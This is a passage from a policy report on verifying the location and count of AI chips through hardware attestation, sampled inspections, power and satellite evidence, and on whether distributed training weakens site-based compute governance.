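The closest working prototype, described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), ties a program to a known company's data centre. It addresses the same problem, that proving identity does not prove location. A dishonest operator could run a customer's confidential virtual machine on hardware at its own premises and relay other evidence from a respectable cloud company.

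Their design combines evidence from two sources. One is the attestation report of the virtual machine, which rests on a key from the processor's manufacturer. The other comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in the server, whose key the cloud company has certified as belonging to a machine in its data centre. The stronger version works as follows:

1. As the server starts, it records measurements of its firmware and system software in the TPM.
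2. The server creates an attestation key that works only while those measurements match an approved state. The TPM signs a digest of the matching public key.
3. The virtual machine includes a digest of the same public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks that both sets of evidence are fresh, that they refer to the same key and that their measurements agree.

The certificate identifies the machine, and the matching evidence shows that the virtual machine is running on it. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that an attacker who controls all the server's software cannot combine evidence from two machines, assuming nobody tampers with the hardware.

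The researchers built a prototype with Intel processors and tested it both on a virtual machine managed by Google Cloud and on a server they controlled down to the hardware. They ran each operation 500 times.

| Operation | Managed virtual machine | Directly controlled server |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report from the TPM (simulated in software on the virtual machine) | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
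| Attestation report from the processor | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison of the two | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Sum | About 0.6 seconds | About 1.9 seconds |

Rezabek and colleagues give only the 0.6-second total. The sum for the controlled server is less certain, because the paper describes that server as Google's in one place and local in another. Either time would be short enough for regular checks, and the firm's 1,250 servers could all run the procedure at once.

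The prototype covers the server's main processor, not its AI chips. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia chips together, so a verifier might be able to link the TPM's evidence to the eight AI chips in each server.

A more serious problem is that the design depends on the cloud company being honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. This is reasonable if the firm in the example rents space from Google. It doesn't help if the firm owns the data centre, because the firm under suspicion would then be vouching for its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could instead certify machines on private premises, with tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion.

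The certificate also shows where a machine was when somebody certified it. The design relies on the company erasing the sensitive keys when hardware leaves the protected site. If the company secretly moved a server and kept the keys, the certificate would still look valid, so a verifier concerned about resale would need to add timing checks or inspections.

### If someone extracts a key

The main objection to mutual attestation is that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make another device impersonate that chip. There are three replies, none of which is complete.

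Tamper evidence makes extraction risky. Petrie and Aarne argue that a verifier only needs an enclosure that shows damage well enough for tampering with many chips to be noticed, not one that destroys the chip when someone opens it. Each chip could also send a regular signal that its enclosure is intact, and the verifier could investigate any chip that stopped sending it.

A chip can also generate its key when needed instead of storing it permanently. It derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences that make each circuit behave slightly differently. Petrie and Aarne would similarly derive a key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall, so that opening the wall would change the mesh and destroy the key. This needs no battery, but the key still has to exist inside the device while the device is using it.

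An inspector could test whether the real chips are there by picking servers at random, disconnecting them from the network and having each chip sign a new challenge. If impostors had replaced 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, checking 44 chips at random would find at least one impostor 99 per cent of the time.

The protection needed depends on the prover. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. At the earlier price of about $37,500 a chip, a reseller would have no reason to extract keys if doing so cost more than that per chip sold. A state building a secret cluster might pay much more.

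## Inspection, power use and satellite imagery

A prover who has copied a chip's key still has to put something in the rack, where an inspector can examine it. Inspection also needs no new hardware. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that visits could begin immediately, while secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away. The main obstacle is political, because the prover has to let the verifier's staff into the building.

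### A register and a first count

An inspector counting chips needs a list to compare the count against. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could build a worldwide list. They would track each chip from the factory through packaging and shipping, and if a chip disappeared on the way, its last holder would be responsible for it. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. A directory would link each chip's unique number to its buyer, and the owner would have to report any resale or damage.

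A directory that starts now would miss chips already in use. Companies had bought hundreds of thousands of these by 2023, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate many of them. The firm in the example is an easier case because the seller can list the 10,000 chips it shipped.

American investigators already combine sales records with visits. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that American and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed's premises in person a month later. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reports that a US government statement in November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed, which has denied wrongdoing.

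In Shavit's proposal, an inspector would confirm each chip's serial number, read a log of the chip's activity and look for signs of tampering. A co-location check doesn't need the log. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it by eye or electronically. The search for tampering backs up attestation, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signing hardware. Shavit argues that most ways of doing so cause damage that would be almost impossible to hide from an inspector.

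A firm worried about its secrets could remove the storage drives from the sampled servers and send the servers to a neutral site for inspection. Shavit's proposal allows this, and it works well enough for a rule about who owns the chips. For a co-location claim, the inspector has to collect each server from its rack, because the firm could otherwise send it from another city. The inspector also has to see the chips soon after naming them, because a firm that has a day to produce a chip can fetch it from a second site.

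### How many chips to check

Shavit expects one inspector to verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking all of the firm's chips could take ten inspectors a full year, but checking a random sample takes much less work.

Suppose a share *f* of the chips is missing. Each random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − *f*, so *s* checks all do so with probability (1 − *f*)ˢ. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

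1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

The table shows how many checks this requires for the firm's 10,000 chips.

| Chips missing | Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 750 | 7.5% | 39 | 60 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 598 | 919 |

The formula allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice. Avoiding repeats reduces the 299 checks only to about 294. But sampling is a poor way to find a very small gap. If only one chip were missing, the inspector would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering it.

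A clean result is also weaker evidence against a small gap than against a large one. Twenty-nine clean checks are good evidence that the firm has not sold 1,000 chips, but if it had sold 100, the same number of checks would find a gap only a quarter of the time.

The 29 required checks must be independent. Each server holds eight chips, and a firm that sells chips will probably sell whole servers, so looking at every chip in one server counts as a single check. An inspector who reads all 32 serial numbers in four servers has therefore made only four checks, which would find a gap only 34 per cent of the time if a tenth of the servers were missing. The inspector should pick 29 servers at random from the list of 1,250 and look at every chip in each.

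Chips that are absent for legitimate reasons can cause false alarms. If one chip in 200 is out for repair, a sample of 299 will include at least one absent chip about 78 per cent of the time, even if the firm has sold none. The firm should therefore give the inspector a list of absent chips before the sample is drawn. The inspector then samples from the remaining chips, asks the firm to explain any that are missing, and checks the listed chips against repair records.

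Shavit uses a formula of the same form to look for chips that took part in a forbidden training run. Here *f* is the proportion of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the probability that a participating chip recorded evidence of the run. Large runs are easier to catch because they use more of the chips. If an owner has 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspectors need 60 checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁶ operations. For a run the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, they need about 24,300 checks a year.

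### Replica servers in a warehouse

The sampling figures assume that the inspector chooses the sample and will always notice if a sampled chip is missing. A criminal case involving Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer, gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user, and a shipping company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing the real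 servers, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff.

The manufacturer audited one such warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that some of the same replicas reappeared at a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates to December 2025. According to prosecutors, one of the defendants and another broker had used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

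One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *假伺服器掩護真走私*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against him and Chang remain unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

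If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have solved the problem. When nearly all the real servers have gone, *f* is close to 1, and a single reliable check is enough to expose the scheme. The trouble is that a replica may pass. If it does so with probability *r*, the chance of finding a gap falls to

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))ˢ

Suppose 10 per cent of the chips are missing, with replicas in their place, and a replica passes a check nine times out of ten. The inspector then needs 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a replica, compared with 29 if replicas never passed. If replicas always pass, no number of checks will reveal the missing chips.

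The inspector may not have been free to choose the sample either. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The formula requires a random sample, so it does not apply when an auditor looks only at what the host offers.

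Looking at servers and counting them does not show which chips are inside or whether they work. A powered test would have shown both. The inspector would power up randomly chosen servers away from any network and have each chip sign a fresh challenge, which neither a replica nor the wrong chip could do correctly. A short timed challenge would then show whether the chips could compute at the expected speed. To pass, the owner would need working chips and the right keys, which are much harder to obtain than empty cases with labels.

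The test is inconvenient in a warehouse because a server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary wall socket can supply. Inspectors would have to bring a suitable power supply or take the sampled servers somewhere that has one. But they would need to test only a few dozen servers, and without the test they could only trust the labels.

### Keeping the count up to date

Even a perfect inspection can confirm where the chips are only until the inspector leaves. The firm could sell 1,000 chips the next morning and move them in one large lorry, since they fill 125 servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, or about 16 tonnes in total.

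Repeat visits limit how long such a sale can stay hidden. An inspector could make ten checks a month instead of 30 once a quarter. If the firm had sold a tenth of the chips, the first visit after the sale would have a 65 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, and three visits together would have a 96 per cent chance. This takes about the same amount of checking but gives the verifier a chance to discover the sale two months earlier. The visits should be unannounced, because a firm with a week's notice might borrow chips to fill its racks.

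Cameras can monitor a data centre between inspections. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded the preparation of the replicas in the Super Micro case. Data centres commonly have cameras already, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors would more likely install their own and point them at the chips.

If inspectors test the servers before a camera starts recording, the footage only has to show that the same machines have stayed in place. The test is needed because a real server can't be distinguished from a replica on camera. If the recording is interrupted, the verifier can no longer be sure that the machines are the same and has to sample the chips again.

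Inspectors could also monitor the doors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the START I arms treaty, which had detailed rules for continuous monitoring. At a data centre, the prover and verifier would jointly watch everything that came in or out. They would have far fewer places to watch than with cameras covering every rack, but they would have to recognise AI chips inside a crate or under other equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a stricter arrangement in which inspectors are always present.

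Seals save work on later visits. Once an inspector has tested a server, a tamper-evident seal across its case shows whether anyone has opened it since. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it puts specially made seals on containers of that material. An intact seal shows that the chips are still in the server, but the inspector also has to see the server to confirm that it is still in the building.

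Data centres need more maintenance than stores of nuclear material. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day. If repairing one in five of those faults meant opening a server, the firm would break roughly one seal a day. Inspectors could let the firm make repairs on camera and then reseal the servers themselves at their next visit, but until then only the camera would protect those servers.

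Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than 50 years of international monitoring under more than a dozen nuclear agreements. That history shows rival states will sometimes accept intrusive checks, but it is weaker evidence about how many inspectors an AI agreement would need. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could sample a world stock of 10 million chips often enough to catch training runs of 10²⁵ operations. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Finding small sales at individual sites would take many more inspectors.

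### What an electricity meter shows

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case also allege that Chang helped produce false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. An electricity supply would have been harder to fake. At the earlier price of $37,500 a chip, $2.5 billion buys about 67,000 chips, which would need more than 90 megawatts to run. A call to the local grid operator could have shown whether the buyer had a connection of that size.

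To convert electrical power into a number of chips, a verifier divides the site's power *P* by the power each chip needs:

*n* ≤ *P* / (*p* × *k*)

Here *p* is the power of one chip with its share of the server, and *k* allows for cooling and electrical losses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, so *p* is about 1.2 kilowatts. Adding a sixth for cooling and losses gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure used to estimate 14 megawatts for the firm's 10,000 chips. The table's figures for newer chips are based on an assumed 130 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack, a round figure for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, plus the same sixth.

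| Chip | Power with share of server | Power with cooling and losses | Most chips on 14 MW | Most chips on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.2 kW | 1.4 kW | 10,000 | 71,000 |
| Blackwell, in a 72-chip rack | 1.8 kW | 2.1 kW | 6,700 | 48,000 |

These limits apply to chips running at full power. They are also limits on the number of chips, which is a poor guide to computing capacity. For example, 6,700 newer chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 are equivalent to almost 17,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips' computing performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A site that replaced its chips after two years could therefore do about 2.6 times as much computing with the same power.

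A meter reading limits how many chips could be running at full power, but it doesn't show that any are. If the firm claims that all 10,000 of its H100s are running at full power and the meter shows 5 megawatts, at most 3,600 of them can be. A reading of 14 megawatts does not prove the claim, because ordinary servers or electric heaters could use the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that more than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI.

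Selling 1,000 chips would reduce the firm's full load by 1.4 megawatts. A meter can easily measure this drop, but the verifier has to know what caused it. Chips use less power when they are idle, and a cloud company's load varies with its customers' work. The verifier could remove most of this variation by reading the meter during a timed challenge, when every chip should be busy. The firm could still make up the missing 1.4 megawatts with other equipment, such as heaters, but an inspector in the building would have a good chance of noticing it.

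The utility's meter records only electricity from the grid, so it misses power from the firm's own generators. In a shared building, it also combines every tenant's use. Meters on each rack avoid both problems and show where in the hall the power goes, but the verifier has to install and seal hundreds of them.

Rack meters could also provide evidence of what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector measure the power used by an approved job while reviewing its code. The verifier could later compare new readings with this baseline without seeing the code again. Without such a baseline, an owner willing to train more slowly, perhaps by 20 per cent, might make the power use of training resemble that of other work. Readings near zero are easier to interpret because chips that draw no power are not training anything, but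 those chips may still be in the racks or may have left the country.

### Cooling equipment and satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. Much of this equipment is on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. An analyst can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each one removes and convert the total into a number of chips.

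Small uncertainties in this calculation add up. Suppose an image of the firm's building shows 15 cooling units, each able to remove about 1 megawatt of heat.

1. Up to three of the units may be spares, so the chips and servers produce at most 12 to 15 megawatts of heat.
2. The analyst's estimate of each unit's capacity may be wrong by 20 per cent in either direction, which widens the range to between 9.6 and 18 megawatts.
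3. The image does not show which chips are inside. At 1.8 kilowatts each, 9.6 megawatts is enough for about 5,300 newer chips. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 18 megawatts is enough for 15,000 H100s.

The highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest, even though the analyst has counted every unit correctly and assumed that the building contains only AI chips. If the firm had sold 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s, the remaining 6,000 would still fall within this range. Better information about the cooling units would narrow the range but would not reveal the sale, because the units would stay on the roof after the chips were removed.

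Satellite images are more useful for following construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite detection of new data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure as highly feasible within a year. But according to the paper, images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Cooling may be the best clue, because some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, which might look different from outside. However, some H100s are air-cooled, and a state could probably disguise the difference.

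The firm's building would not stand out for its power use either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and the firm's, at 14 megawatts, would be one of them. This is a serious problem for anyone searching for undeclared sites, but less so for a verifier who already has the firm's address.

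If the verifier knows the address, a satellite image can at least show that a claim is impossible. A building with cooling for only 2 megawatts of heat can run about 1,700 H100s at full power, not 10,000. The other 8,300 might be in storage there or at another site, and the verifier would have to send an inspector to find out.

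## Whether large training runs still need a single site

If some of the firm's chips turn out to be at a second site, an exporter mainly needs to know whether that site is licensed. A verifier enforcing a limit on training also has to ask whether the two sites could train one model together. Much of the case for looking for co-located chips assumes that they could not:

1. Chips that train a large model have to exchange large amounts of data constantly.
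2. Only chips on one site can exchange data fast enough.
3. A verifier who finds every large co-located cluster has therefore found every place where a large training run can happen.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that the most advanced training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It warns that such training could become physically hard to detect within a decade if training across multiple sites keeps scaling up. It also cites doubts about whether multi-site training methods can keep pace with the leading models.

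### How much data training moves

After each batch, chips average their corrections, called gradients. One round of computing and averaging is called a step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is about 1.34 terabytes.

A 10 Tbit/s link carries 1.25 terabytes a second, so it moves the whole set of gradients in about 1.1 seconds. That is about a tenth of the 10 seconds that Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a reasonable length for a step. Over a 100 Mbit/s broadband line, the same exchange would take about 30 hours, and the exchanges for a run of 100,000 steps would take about 340 years.

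Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of chips exchanges roughly 100 gigabytes a second with other groups during training, but only about a megabyte a second when running a finished model to answer users' questions. The claim that training needs constant, heavy communication is therefore correct for the ordinary training method.

However, only the chips that share one copy of the model need very fast links to each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that such a group has dozens or low hundreds of chips. Groups that hold separate copies only have to exchange gradients once per step. At 128 chips to a group, the firm's 10,000 chips would hold 78 copies. Each group would normally have to be in one place, but the groups could be farther apart if the links between them were good enough.

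Companies have practical reasons to keep the groups together anyway. *Agora* (2026), which is about training over the internet, explains that in ordinary training all the chips advance in lockstep, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip, and one broken device can stall the whole run. Ordinary training works best with identical chips, a fast network whose layout the operator knows, and hardware that seldom fails.

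### Linking sites with more fibre

A company can run ordinary training across two campuses if it buys enough fibre. Each campus first averages the gradients from its own groups, so only one set of gradients has to cross in each direction, however many chips the campus has. For the 671-billion-parameter model, 25 fibres of 400 Gbit/s each would provide the 10 Tbit/s link. Distance hardly matters, because 1,000 km of fibre adds 5 milliseconds to an exchange that takes more than a second.

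Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), cited in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), concluded that developers could link very large data centres to get around the limits of local power grids. Their example connects 23 data centres with 4,800 km of fibre and draws 10 gigawatts in total.

An average site in that example would draw about 435 megawatts, roughly 30 times as much as the firm's. Each site would itself be a very large cluster, so a verifier searching for large clusters would probably find all 23. But the verifier could mistake them for 23 separate projects and underestimate the largest model they could train together.

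### Training that exchanges less data

The other way to train across sites is to exchange less. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes how it works:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, *H*, without contacting the others.
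3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find out how its copy has changed.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

If *θ* stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round and *θ*ₘ for those of site *m* after *H* steps, the average over *M* sites is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(*θ* − *θ*ₘ)

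The update also carries over part of the previous rounds' movement, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

The sites exchange data once every *H* steps instead of at every step, which cuts the total data sent by a factor of *H*. In the original method, the chips wait while the sites send each exchange in one burst. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues, so the link carries a smaller, steadier flow.

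In that version, all the sites still have to stay synchronised, so one slow site can delay the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reduces this waiting by letting the copies of the model agree only approximately, and tests the method on models of up to a billion parameters. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by using a central program to merge updates from whichever sites have reported, with more weight given to those that have processed more data. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

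Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SparseLoCo, which picks the 64 largest values from each block of 4,096 and stores each one in 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position in the block. A site therefore sends 64 × 14 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 bits, or about 146 times less data. The site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of that to the next round.

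The table applies these savings to the 671-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps. It uses the settings from *Covenant-72B*, in which sites exchange data every 30 steps. The gradients in the example already use 16 bits per value, so compression reduces them by a factor of 73, not 146.

| What each site sends | Average rate |
|---|---|
| All gradients, at every step | 1,070 Gbit/s |
| All differences, every 30 steps | 36 Gbit/s |
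| Compressed differences, every 30 steps | 0.5 Gbit/s |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody appears to have trained a model of this size with these settings. A site also has to download the other sites' updates, so its incoming traffic grows with the number of sites. Even so, half a gigabit a second is an ordinary business internet connection. If the model's quality does not suffer, training no longer needs a link that only a data centre can provide.

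### What the largest runs have shown

Lidin and colleagues say their model came from the largest collaborative training run yet done over the internet, with participants around the world. Anyone could join or leave, and the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The table compares their model with two earlier ones trained over the internet and two trained in central clusters. The number of operations is an estimate from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. MMLU is a test with four possible answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

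| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Central cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
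| LLaMA-2-70B | Central cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better on MMLU than both centrally trained models and worse than both on two tests of common sense. On one of those, HellaSwag, it scored 80.6 per cent against 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does show that training this way did not ruin the model. According to Rahman, the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, so slow connections added little time to the run.

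Covenant-72B's training run was still small by current standards. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 80 times as many. Covenant-72B used only about half of the 10²⁴ operations above which the draft treaty would ban training a new model, and it roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which dates from 2023.

Google's experiments compare the methods more carefully, but on smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* trained versions of Gemma 4 with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, each on eight separate groups of chips. At every size, the model performed about as well as one trained the ordinary way. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks, against 70.1 per cent with ordinary training.

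These results suggest that training can spread over several sites with little loss of quality, at least for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about much larger runs, because that loss depends on both model size and the number of sites, and nobody has published a test with hundreds of sites.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman used a simulation to estimate what would happen at larger scales. It assumes that a developer who wants to avoid a legal limit on training keeps every site below the draft treaty's threshold for registering a cluster. The developer connects the sites over ordinary internet lines with 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth and 100 milliseconds of latency.

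The simulation multiplies the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. This factor is itself the product of several smaller ones:

- Exchanging data only occasionally loses about 2 to 10 per cent of the computing in the runs that Rahman modelled.
- Compression loses about 1 per cent.
- Averaging many copies that have learned from different data usually causes the largest loss. The run keeps between 15 and 90 per cent of its computing after this loss, depending mostly on the size of the model and the number of copies.
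- If several sites share one copy of the model, compressing the intermediate results that they send each other causes a further loss.

Rahman estimates that a training run equivalent to 10²⁵ operations in one cluster would cost about three times as much if the chips were scattered. Reaching the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations with scattered chips would take more than 100 times as much spending on hardware as reaching 10²⁵.

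The resulting models would also be worse than one would expect from those numbers. Small sites have little memory, so they train a model that is too small for the amount of computing they spend on it. Rahman calculates that a scattered run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned central run of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh when a model is only slightly too small, but here the model would train on about 50 times the ideal amount of data for its size. A developer could therefore break a legal limit this way without matching the leading models. Rahman's conclusion that scattered chips could produce models as capable as today's best seems too strong.

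All these estimates are uncertain, because Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters. The simulation extrapolates these penalties to up to 250 times as many copies. It also assumes that the developer has plenty of fresh training data, can train for up to two years and loses no time to slow or broken sites. Rahman says the developer could still exceed the legal limits in six months, though with a less capable model.

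*SPICE* (2026), published in November, proposes a way to reduce the loss from averaging many copies. Each site exchanges fewer values, but with more of the other sites, and the paper reports that this limits the decline in quality as the number of copies grows. If the result holds for large models, Rahman's estimates for runs with many sites may be too pessimistic.

The 100-millisecond delay made no significant difference in the simulation, because each exchange of data takes far longer than that. The timed challenges discussed earlier can detect that two groups of chips are far apart if the rounds are very short, but the distance would hardly slow this kind of training. Two sites could therefore fail a co-location check and still train a model together.

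### What companies do when nothing stops them

A company that faces no limit has little reason to pay three times as much to scatter its chips among small sites, but it may still want to combine several large sites. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported in 2024 that the leading clusters had reached 100,000 chips and that power supplies, permits and construction times were making it hard to keep training on one site. It said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. The report is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has trained a model this way, because it is an outside firm's account of their plans.

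Google reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) that it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard says existing connections between data centres can provide. The run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional methods of synchronising the sites. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

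A 12-billion-parameter model is far smaller than leading models, and Douillard does not say that Google has trained any of its flagship models this way. But its reasons for developing the method apply to large models too. One is that hardware failures become constant in very large clusters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, Google's method kept 88 per cent of the computing time useful. With ordinary training, the figure was 58 per cent if training could continue on fewer chips after a failure, and 27 per cent if it could not.

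Another reason is that the company can use chips that would otherwise be idle. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the team repeatedly added spare chips for part of the run, up to three times the original number. The run finished 38 per cent sooner with the same total computing, and the model was about as good. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve these methods, even if no one wants to use them to evade a limit.

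A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* asked Naci Cankaya, whose network taps came up earlier, whether his design would require a ban on training across data centres. Cankaya replied that such training was an edge case, because upcoming clusters would probably be so large that companies would not need to combine several for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If a company insisted, he suggested, inspectors could treat each site as a separate island and randomly sample the traffic between them.

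Cankaya's prediction is plausible for declared projects, since a single site is simpler to run and avoids the cost of long-distance links. But it depends on companies being able to build sites as fast as their plans grow, which SemiAnalysis doubted in 2024. Cankaya does not claim that the prediction covers hidden projects. When another reader objected that governments could help companies build secret data centres, he agreed that this was a very important problem but said his design did not try to solve it.

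### Tracking chips or tracking sites

Scher and Thiergart reach a different conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because they assume that states have agreed to restrict training and that one of them is trying to cheat. Much like Cankaya, they expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres if there are no restrictions, but they expect a state cheating on a ban to spread the work out to hide it.

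Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing more on chips than on data centres, for four reasons. Many data centres can act as one, and secret data centres may be hard to find. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, which is AI work. Finally, only a few companies take part in making the chips, so governments can monitor the supply chain. They would still track both, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target.

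The two positions are compatible. Cankaya mainly describes what would be cheapest for a company, while Scher and Thiergart ask what a state would accept to avoid being caught. A threefold increase in cost would deter most companies, but it might not deter a government that believed its security depended on the result. Such a government could also accept a slower run or a somewhat weaker model.

However, the higher cost of scattered training helps the verifier. If the extra cost comes mostly from using more chips, a run that would take 10,000 chips in one building would take about 30,000 when scattered. A state would then have to obtain three times as many chips without anyone noticing. Rahman therefore considers a chip registry especially effective against scattered training. Rahman also recommends whistleblower programmes, surprise inspections and limits on how much computing power and memory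 a site can have without registering, but considers limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic much less useful, because a determined developer could get around them.

A registry works only if the chips stay at their registered locations. Rahman suggests that chips could report their locations, and that authorities should investigate if many chips stopped reporting. Co-location checks could likewise verify that chips haven't moved, covering many at once, which makes them more useful for keeping track of known chips than for finding sites that can host large training runs.

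Under a ban, the verifier would also have to monitor small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. A rule that exempted every site below 10,000 chips would leave all of them unmonitored.

### Reinforcement learning

The argument for co-location weakens further when a developer uses reinforcement learning, a stage that usually follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts can take much of the computing, and it is the same kind of work as answering a user's question.

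Chips that only produce text do not need to exchange gradients. As mentioned above, a rack of 72 such chips would send only about a megabyte per second, which a home broadband line with enough upload speed could carry.

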